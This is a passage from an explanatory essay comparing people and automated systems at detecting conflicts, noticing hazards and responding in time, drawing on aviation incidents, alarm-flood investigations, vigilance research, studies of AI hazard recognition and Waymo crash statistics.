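and the distance between them at that moment is the length of r + vt. For example, suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying north. The other is 40 miles further east and 34 miles further north, and is flying west. The formula shows that they will be closest in about 4.6 minutes, at a distance of 4.2 miles. The usual minimum away from airports is five miles, so this is a conflict.

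Each check takes perhaps thirty arithmetic operations. Checking all 1,431 pairs takes about 43,000 operations, which a processor doing a billion a second finishes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Even 5,000 aircraft, with 12.5 million pairs, would take under half a second, and software can avoid most of that work by skipping pairs that are far apart.

Machine tracking has other weaknesses. The prediction goes wrong as soon as one aircraft turns, unless the computer also knows its flight plan. Transponders share a radio frequency for their replies, so in dense traffic some replies overlap and get lost. Transponder codes usually identify each aircraft, but machines, like people, have trouble tracking unlabelled objects in a crowd. Plain radar echoes and objects in a camera picture carry no labels, so the software has to match each new detection to an object it was already following.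 There are 120 ways to match five detections to five objects, and 3.6 million ways to match ten to ten. Good algorithms find the best match without trying them all, but when objects pass close together, several matches may fit almost equally well, and the software can swap two identities.

### Missing the unexpected

Senders's model is about how often people look at things, but a person can look straight at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a video, and many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

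Experts also miss things in their own work. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked directly at it. Expertise seems to help a little, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that no one in a comparison group of novices noticed the gorilla.

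The gorilla that the radiologists missed was irrelevant to lung disease, but people also miss things that matter to their task. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 people who were not pilots land a simulated aircraft. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway, and 42 of the 60 did not notice it. The experimenters then asked the participants whether they had seen anything on the runway, which was a strong hint, and had them land again. This time a small plane flew across the runway, and 30 missed it.

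| What the automation controlled | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path and speed | 85% | 45% |
| Speed only | 50% | 35% |
| Nothing | 75% | 70% |

Each row covers only 20 people, and trained pilots might do better. Still, the people who flew by hand hardly improved after the hint, probably because they had no attention to spare. Those with full automation had plenty of spare attention but at first did not use it to watch the runway, which resembles complacency (checking an automated system too rarely). So reducing a person's workload is not enough to make them notice more.

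### Watching for a long time

Attention also fades when very little happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and reported when it occasionally made a double step.

Mackworth found a clear drop in detections after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to pay attention made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. The drop may start well before the half-hour, as *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes,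 with half of it in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In terms of signal detection theory, a tired watcher might become less able to tell a real signal from a harmless event, or might want more evidence before reporting one. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people had raised their threshold for reporting, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people had become less able to tell signals from harmless events. Some early researchers thought that the answer depended on how fast events arrive, with ability falling more at high rates, but recent work casts doubt on whether ability falls at all. A simpler possibility is that people sometimes daydream. They then report nothing, right or wrong, and in the data this is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower ability. The difference matters in practice because telling people to report doubtful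 cases might fix a high threshold but would do little for daydreaming.

Software applies the same threshold in its tenth hour as in its first, although its sensors can get dirty or drift. This advantage over people matters most on a long, quiet watch, so it has little to do with how complex the task is.

### Alarm floods

Alarms are meant to spare people from watching everything at once. Automated systems monitor continuously, and a person responds when an alarm sounds. But in refineries and power stations, a single fault can upset everything connected to it and set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Guidance from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

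The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the alarm rates recommended by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) with rates observed in plants. The observed rates are old figures from Matrikon, a software company.

| | Average alarms per day | Peak in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
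| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other | 900 | 180 |

Priority labels should help operators decide what to deal with first, but they lose their value if too many alarms have high priority. EEMUA recommends giving 5% of alarms high priority, but the observed share was 35%. Before an explosion at a Texaco refinery, 275 alarms were active within eleven minutes and 87% had high priority, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021).

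Operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced a flood of alarms before a fire killed two workers there in September 2022. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one control desk in the twelve hours before the fire. The day before, the desk had averaged about nine an hour. In the last two hours, operators received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes, and at the highest rate they had about two seconds for each.

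During those hours, naphtha, a flammable liquid, was overflowing into a drum meant for fuel gas. An alarm for a high level in the drum sounded at 6:10 p.m., but an operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17. In those seven minutes, the desk received 55 alarms. The most frequent alarm of all was an important clue, because it was for high flow into the drum from the unit the naphtha was coming from. It sounded 22 times in one minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

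The CSB concluded that simple filters would have made the flood of alarms more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. One such filter keeps an alarm from sounding again until the reading has moved well back into the normal range. Alarms sounded 765 times in the last 75 minutes, and six of them accounted for nearly half of that total. But 203 different alarms sounded, and even if each had sounded only once, the operators would have had 27 every ten minutes. To end the flood, the system would also have had to group related alarms or suppress those that no longer mattered.

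Monthly averages can hide such floods. The International Society of Automation (ISA) recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time. That allows roughly seven hours a month, which could all fall on one shift. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for single floods, and that recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2025).

### Ground vehicles, drones and touch

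Touch offers another way to reach people whose eyes and ears are already busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested it at Cranfield University in England with 18 students and research staff. The participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone through four camera views. Eight other vehicles surrounded the car, all on one level, and fourteen other drones surrounded the drone at three heights. In each trial, up to three of these suddenly converged on the participant's vehicle from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants then reported, with no time limit, how many had approached, from where and in what order.

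They did this with the screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. A one-second buzz on the back gave the direction of each approaching vehicle. For drones, another buzz on the chest or abdomen showed whether the hazard was above or below. Each participant did three trials in each of the six conditions. After every trial, they rated their awareness with SART, the self-rating method described earlier, and their workload with a standard NASA questionnaire.

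| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, air | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, air | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. The vest raised awareness ratings, with or without the screens, and did not significantly change workload. It appeared to help more in the air, but the study was too small to confirm this or to rule out a modest increase in workload. In separate ratings of understanding, only the screens and vest together did significantly better than the screens alone.

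The fall in awareness scores mostly shows that people found the drone task harder, because SART subtracts the demand of the situation from the score. With screens alone, the average fell by 5.3 points between ground and air. Higher ratings of demand lowered it by 5.6 points and lower ratings of understanding by 2.1, while participants' reports of having more attention available raised it by 2.4. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately participants answered questions about the hazards, which would have been a more direct test. Oddly, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with working screens. The vest may have given them a clearer picture, or they may have felt more confident because they had only a few buzzes to interpret.

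The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of volume, because the drone task had more places a hazard could come from but no more hazards at once, and it added height and a more complicated code for the vest. No machine did the same task for comparison. The vest's signals came from the simulator, which had the position of every vehicle, whereas a real vest would depend on sensors.

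## Understanding and predicting unfamiliar situations

Computers cope well when a familiar problem gets bigger, as when more aircraft appear on a screen. A burst engine, or a flag that means there are divers in the water, poses a different problem, because a pilot or a computer may detect it at once and still not know what it means or what will happen next.

### How experts recognise a situation

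Experts mostly recognise situations instead of working them out. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had hardly any advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught the master to see groups of pieces as familiar units, but had not improved his memory in general.

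When the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, he found that they rarely compared several plans. They recognised the kind of fire and knew from that what to expect, what to watch and what usually works. Recognition also lets an expert fill gaps in the available information. For example, a pilot who hears a bang and sees one engine warning already expects a loss of thrust.

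These expectations help people notice when something is new. In Klein's best-known case, firefighters were spraying what looked like a kitchen fire, but the room was too hot and too quiet for one, and the water had little effect. The commander ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor soon collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He told the story afterwards, so he may have remembered the events as neater than they were, and nobody counts the times a commander felt uneasy and nothing happened.

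In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors of judgement, agreed on when to trust this kind of intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had plenty of practice with feedback. Neither condition holds in a truly new failure, so an expert may mistake it for the most similar problem they know, or fall back on reasoning slowly from how the system works.

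### How machines classify and predict

A conventional image classifier has a fixed list of categories. It calculates a score z for each one and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃ + …)

Suppose a harbour camera's software can recognise only buoys, boats and kayaks, and a diver flag comes into view. If the flag scores 2, 1 and 0 for those categories, the software reports a buoy with a probability of 67%, a boat with 24% and a kayak with 9%. All three are wrong, but the formula that converts scores to probabilities has no option for "none of these". Some detectors score each category separately and can report nothing, but then they miss the flag.

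Prediction also relies on assumptions that may not hold in unfamiliar situations. The formula for finding conflicts between aircraft assumes that they fly straight. A program that learns from recorded traffic can do better because it also learns where aircraft usually turn, but only while traffic resembles the recordings.

A longer list of categories would help only up to a point. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, argue that no list of hazards can be complete, because the same action can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. They instead describe hazards as violations of written safety rules, and use a vision-language model (trained on huge numbers of images and texts to answer questions about pictures) to check each image against the rules. Their collection has 54 safety standards and 3,006 images of traffic, building sites and warehouses. However,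 they removed clauses with words such as "except" and "unless" to keep the rules unambiguous, and these exceptions may be what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

### Qantas Flight 32

People who want to keep pilots in the cockpit often point to Qantas Flight 32. On 4 November 2010, the crew of an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people heard two bangs while climbing out of Singapore. A disc in one of the left engines had burst, and the pieces had torn through the wing and into the belly, damaging about 650 wires. ATSB (2013), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, lists effects on hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, landing gear and fuel. The damage went beyond what the aircraft's safety analysis had modelled, so it was new to the designers as well as the crew.

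The A380's monitoring system, called ECAM, detects faults and shows a procedure for each, with the most urgent first. In one incident, it began by reporting an overheating turbine, then listed dozens of other problems, system by system. The crew had to work out how these problems were related.

About nine minutes after the bangs, the pilots saw a warning about the yellow hydraulic system. This puzzled them, because the engines on the right wing power that system and all the damage seemed to be on the left. They wondered whether ECAM had failed, so they checked the engine and hydraulic pages. After some discussion, they decided that ECAM was probably working and carried on with its procedures. Airbus later found that every message matched a real condition.

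The second officer went into the cabin to look for more information. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him the view from the tail camera on the entertainment screen. Fuel was streaming from the left wing. The crew had started moving fuel between tanks as part of the engine procedure, but they decided not to move any more because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact.

The first round of procedures took about 50 minutes. The crew later said it took them more than an hour to begin to understand what the failure had done to the aircraft. They tested the controls by hand. They also struggled with the program that calculates landing distance. The ATSB later found that the program's method was too conservative for an aircraft with many failures. They landed an hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

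This is good evidence that people can work out what is happening in a situation no one planned for, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The cockpit was designed for two pilots and held five, because two extra captains were there for a training check. The five had more than 68,000 flying hours between them, by the figures in *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013). The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew could take their time, and the autopilot flew while they read. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours, which did not include the diagnosis, so the account of their reasoning rests partly on their memory.

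### What accident statistics leave out

Famous rescues are rare, but flight crews routinely make smaller corrections. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), cites an earlier finding that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) traces the figure to safety audits, in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights. Crews also make corrections before anything has gone wrong. In one set of flight data that the NASA team examined, resetting the speed early kept an aircraft from being too fast at 1,000 feet, and no accident database would include that flight.

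The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that this omission distorts how people think about safety. The traditional approach, which he calls Safety I, counts what goes wrong and looks for causes. He wants to add Safety II, the study of why things usually go right, which he attributes to people continually adjusting their work to the conditions. Analyses of aircraft accidents implicate human error in up to 80% of them, but this figure covers only flights that ended badly. Some planners have concluded that aircraft would be safer without pilots. Uber, for example, wanted its proposed air taxis to become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

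Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. In the Second World War, a team planned to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so those other places needed the armour.

Their figures give a rough idea of how much is missed by studying only accidents. Passenger jets have about one fatal accident per five million flights. If a fifth of flights have a malfunction, there are about a million flights with malfunctions for every fatal accident.

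Chandra and colleagues describe the 20% more cautiously, as flights on which a malfunction was a threat to managing the flight path. The figure doesn't mean pilots saved a million flights, because many such faults are probably minor and a computer could deal with some of them. To measure the crew's contribution, researchers would need to know what would have happened without a crew. Faults that occur on one flight in five are also mostly familiar, so the figure is better evidence that people are useful than that they are good at handling novelty.

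The NASA report also found that only 12.4% of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports fully kept to the height and sideways limits of their published arrival routes. This figure is hard to interpret because the data do not show why pilots and controllers depart from the plan so often, or whether doing so makes flights safer. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, puts NASA's argument in stronger terms, with the claim that pilots "consistently save the day". The union has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a fair count would also have to include the times pilots failed to save the day.

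### Crews that misread failures

Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents that a joint US government and industry group reviewed, according to Chandra and colleagues. Malfunctions were also a factor in 15% of the accidents the group studied, or about four of 26. In a later analysis of the group's data, malfunctions often occurred with failures that were hard to assess and failures that designers had not anticipated.

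Two crews can respond differently to the same unfamiliar failure, as happened at Lion Air in 2018. A faulty sensor, as described earlier, made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and neither crew knew about it. The first crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. The next day, in the same aircraft, another captain countered MCAS more than twenty times without finding the cause, and the aircraft crashed less than twelve minutes after take-off. A computer with the same program and inputs would have responded the same way both times.

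Chandra and colleagues reviewed both 737 MAX crashes and three other accidents, including Flight 32. They concluded that experience helped crews and that time pressure and high workload hurt them. They call their observations "somewhat speculative", and the FAA had picked the five cases, so the review doesn't measure how often crews succeed. Its conclusions do fit the contrast between Flight 32, where the crew had almost two hours, and Lion Air. Time is not the whole explanation, though. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 had several minutes and an aircraft that could still fly, but they never understood that it had stalled.

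Even failures that pilots have trained for can be hard to recognise when they come as a surprise. In a 2005 study that Chandra and colleagues describe, 16 airline pilots sat in front of a poster of a Boeing 737 cockpit, believing they were helping to design new alerts. When the experimenter presented malfunctions, the pilots had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the right procedure, even though they were under little time pressure and nobody's life was at risk.

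### Testing AI models on hazards

Ordinary collision-avoidance software can steer a boat around a diver flag, but it doesn't infer from the flag that people may be underwater nearby. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can make such inferences. They used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a custom sign. They edited hazards into some of the pictures because staging them would have been dangerous or impractical. Another AI model scored the answers against human-written descriptions, giving half the marks for naming the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for suggesting a sensible action.

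A fast model scored 0.83 out of 1 in about six seconds, and the best one scored 0.87 in about 59 seconds. With only 40 scenes, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The extra time matters a great deal, because a boat at ten knots travels about 30 metres in six seconds and 300 metres in 59.

The models did worse when they had to choose a particular route from those numbered on the camera image. At least eleven people judged which routes were acceptable. The best model chose an acceptable one in 68% of scenes, with an error range of 52% to 80%. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the rightmost route in 50%.

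Most of the bad answers involved small objects. Of the answers about diver flags, 64% fell in the worst-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1% of those about fires. The models sometimes mistook the flag for a harmless buoy, as a classifier with a fixed list of categories might. In five runs on a real boat, the system took about 30 seconds to choose a path, then handed control to a person as planned. A person raised each alert, so these runs did not test whether the software would detect an unusual situation on its own. A separate automatic monitor showed some promise, but only in a very small test.

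Recognizing that something is unusual is also different from knowing whether it is dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) found that models often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. The study used 610 AI-generated images in four groups: safe, unusual but harmless, dangerous but not unusual, and both unusual and dangerous. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as any model at spotting danger. After seeing four worked examples, it caught 88% of the dangerous scenes, and 82% of the scenes it called dangerous were in fact dangerous.

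These results look less impressive when danger is rare. Half of the test images showed a hazard, so the figures imply false alarms on about 19% of the harmless ones. If only one scene in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than one alert in 200 would be real. Everyday use would probably produce fewer false alarms, because half of the harmless test images were deliberately odd.

When the models had to label each scene as dangerous or not and as odd or not, the best model still got 23% of the labels wrong. In a different set of images, ketchup on a person was mistaken for blood. People also find the distinction between danger and oddness difficult. The researchers, who labelled the images themselves, agreed less about what was odd than about what was dangerous, and they left out images on which they could not agree.

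*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on the hazards they see. The researchers put six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink, into simulated kitchens and tested eleven models. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. A few of these reports might be defensible, since any kitchen has things that can go wrong, but a supervisor who received so many reports would soon stop reading them.

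The table gives results for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was tested on only 100 examples because of the cost, so each row is based on few scenes.

| Hazard | Recognised from images | Recognised with a text description | Corrected with a text description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misused appliance | 29% | 100% | 93% |
| Spoiled food | 50% | 100% | 92% |
| Property damage | 21% | 86% | 36% |
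| Unsanitary conditions | 86% | 93% | 29% |
| Falls and trips | 29% | 76% | 12% |
| Average | 52.5% | 92.5% | 60.1% |

The simulator's text description listed the objects in view and their states. With it, the model recognised almost all of the hazards, so its main weakness in the first column was seeing hazards rather than knowing what is dangerous. But it corrected far fewer hazards than it recognised. The models tended to carry on with the chore they had been given. When the researchers had one copy of a model look only for hazards and report to a second copy that did the chore, most models improved. The largest open Qwen 3 model went from correcting 20% of hazards to 33%. People have a similar problem. The volunteers who were busy landing a simulated aircraft missed a truck on the runway.

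None of these three studies gave people and models the same test under the same time limits, so they do not show whether people or models do better. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the kinds of mistake they made are more informative than their exact scores. Still, general-purpose models with no special training for harbours could usually explain what a fire or a sign meant for a boat, which shows that people are no longer the only ones who can make sense of scenes outside a fixed list.

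### Driverless cars on real roads

According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a Fortune article from November 2026, Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it reports to federal regulators by the miles its cars have driven. For the human drivers' rate, its researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas. They give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

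These results call for caution, partly because the company analyses its own record, although the crash reports are public. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. The cars can also get advice from remote staff, so the software alone does not account for the result. The allowance for unreported crashes is uncertain too, but the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times the true rate to cancel out an 82% difference.

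Deaths are too rare for an equally firm comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) covers eleven types of crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, and did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types. Intersections have many road users and leave little time to react, so this result supports the view that machines handle volume and tempo better than people.

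Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) got a more mixed result in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, which covers several companies' vehicles. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. They matched crashes with similar crashes and did not have the miles driven in each condition, so their figures are weaker evidence about risk than Waymo's. Dusk and turns are also everyday conditions, so the study provides little evidence about rare ones.

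An average can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, five of them in highly unusual situations. If driverless cars covering the same distance have eight injury crashes in ordinary situations and ten in highly unusual ones, their total is 18, which is 82% lower. They would still have twice as many injury crashes as human drivers in the unusual situations.

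In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, Fortune reports, but kept driving on city streets. As with a diver flag, a car can detect a line of patrol cars as an obstacle without understanding what the line is for.

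Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt. If so, these events add nothing to the injury statistics, and the 82% figure may be correct but reveal little about how well the cars understand rare scenes. People also drive into closed roads, and comparing them with Waymo's cars would require a rate for each. But cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way, whereas one driver's mistake doesn't help much in predicting the next driver's. The shared software also lets Waymo correct the whole fleet with one update.

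## Deciding and acting in time

A pilot who has understood a danger still has to choose a response and carry it out in time. A computer can usually do both faster, but this helps less when most of the available time is spent finding out what is wrong.

### The time a choice takes

In the early 1950s, William Hick and Ray Hyman measured how quickly people respond when they have to pick one response out of several. In a typical experiment of this kind, one of several lights comes on and the person presses the matching key. The average response time, T, rises with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options, n:

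T = a + b log₂ n

The constant a is the time it takes to see the light and move the finger, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of options. With plausible values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 for b, a person takes 0.35 seconds to choose between two options, 0.5 seconds for four and 0.65 seconds for eight.

If some options are more likely than others, the average uncertainty, H, replaces log₂ n. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

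H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose one of the eight lights comes on 90% of the time and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally. H then drops from 3 to 0.75, and the average response time drops from 0.65 to 0.31 seconds. But that average is mostly made up of quick responses to the common light. People respond more slowly to the rare lights, and an emergency is more like a rare light.

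The Hick-Hyman law has limits. Proctor and Schneider list practice and how naturally each response fits its signal among the things that change the result. Eye movements are an exception to the law. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* that the eyes start moving equally soon however many responses are possible. In the original experiments, more signals also meant more responses, so Hick and Hyman could not separate the time spent recognising a signal from the time spent choosing a response. *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) tries to measure the two separately.

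The law also predicts much shorter delays than pilots show in practice. With the values above, choosing among a hundred equally likely procedures would take 1.2 seconds. The FAA figures described earlier for avoiding another aircraft allow nine seconds for recognising a collision course and deciding what to do. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, the function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

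A person in a laboratory test knows that a light is about to come on and which key to press, but a surprised pilot first has to notice that something is wrong, believe it and work out what it is. Automation saves the most time when its designers have done that work in advance.

### Responding to a collision advisory

TCAS, the airliner system described earlier, detects a possible collision and chooses a response, but leaves the pilot to carry it out. Its computer divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left. If that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the two aircraft will also be close in height, the computer compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that should leave more room. The two aircraft's systems exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down. The crew hears "Climb, climb",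 for example, and sees on the display how fast to climb. The pilot normally switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

The designers of TCAS assumed that the pilot would respond within five seconds of the first advisory, and within two and a half seconds if the instruction later changed. The standard climb is 1,500 feet per minute, so each second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 feet. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who responds after five seconds gains about 460 feet, allowing for the time it takes to build up the climb, while one who responds after twelve gains about 290. At the altitudes where TCAS gives 25 seconds' notice, its target is a vertical gap of at least 350 feet, so the slower pilot may depend on the other aircraft to make up the difference.

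Many pilots don't respond as the designers assumed. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how crews flew their advisories. The recordings covered nine million flight hours, according to a summary of the study, *What's going on up there?* The study classed only 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the aircraft did not follow the advisory or went the opposite way, and IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the opposite responses alone at 34%. Results were markedly better by 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

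These figures depend heavily on how one scores a response. Airbus cites an April 2021 EUROCONTROL study, apparently an earlier edition of the same one, in which crews responded correctly in 58.7% of cases. In another 29.8%, the crew changed course but did not reach the target, and in the remaining 11.5% they did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. The study used two scoring methods, which probably explains much of the difference. Some responses scored as "opposite" may be slow ones, because an aircraft that is descending when the advisory comes takes a while to start climbing.

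Radar also can't show why a pilot did not comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL said the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses had made flying less safe. The study did find cases where the aircraft passed much closer in height because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few for a statistically firm conclusion.

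Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory while the crew watches. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can follow guidance on the display. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, a reference article for aviation workers, lists the function on every A350 and A380, and on A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. About a third of the A320 family had it in September 2021.

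The SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* estimated the benefit by simulating encounters with models of traffic, pilots' responses and altimeter errors. Automatic responses made flying significantly safer as long as the autopilot started within four seconds, whether half or all of the aircraft had the function. The SESAR team also tried delaying the first advisory by three seconds and having the autopilot respond after two. This fitted better with normal air traffic control, because an encounter that looks dangerous 25 seconds ahead may have resolved itself by 22. A fast response therefore leaves more time to see whether any action is needed.

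Automation can improve some responses and worsen others. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic responses raised the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Training also helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

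### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a working traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). They collided because one crew followed the air traffic controller and the other followed TCAS, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
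|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | Boeing crew starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He noticed the conflict late and gave a reasonable instruction. He didn't know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend as well, because advisories didn't appear on his screen. The Boeing crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision, while he was dealing with another aircraft.

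In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew had already begun to descend, and their manuals were unclear about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. The controller's second call also wrongly reported traffic to their right, when the Boeing was on their left.

Either the TCAS plan or the controller's plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If TCAS had issued no instructions, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. The plans were dangerous only in combination, so a more accurate system or a more alert controller could still have caused the same problem if neither had access to the other's instructions.

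The International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities settled the conflict by deciding that TCAS instructions take precedence over a controller's (Airbus, 2023). TCAS coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates every second, whereas a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. TCAS could already reverse its instructions if one aircraft went the wrong way, but it did not do so at Überlingen. The designers later changed the software to detect such cases better.

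### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force lets a computer fly the recovery manoeuvre when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed for the F-16 fighter, is for pilots who have lost consciousness, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in something else. A warning may not be enough for these pilots, who might not hear it or might pull the wrong way.

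The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, adding a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position. The computer flies this recovery only when the predicted path is about to touch the margin, and then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time.

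Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 125 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up loses about another 210 metres before the aircraft is level. If rolling upright takes one second, the computer has to start the recovery at about 335 metres, plus the safety margin. If a pilot needed two seconds to notice the danger and react, the danger would have to become apparent 250 metres higher.

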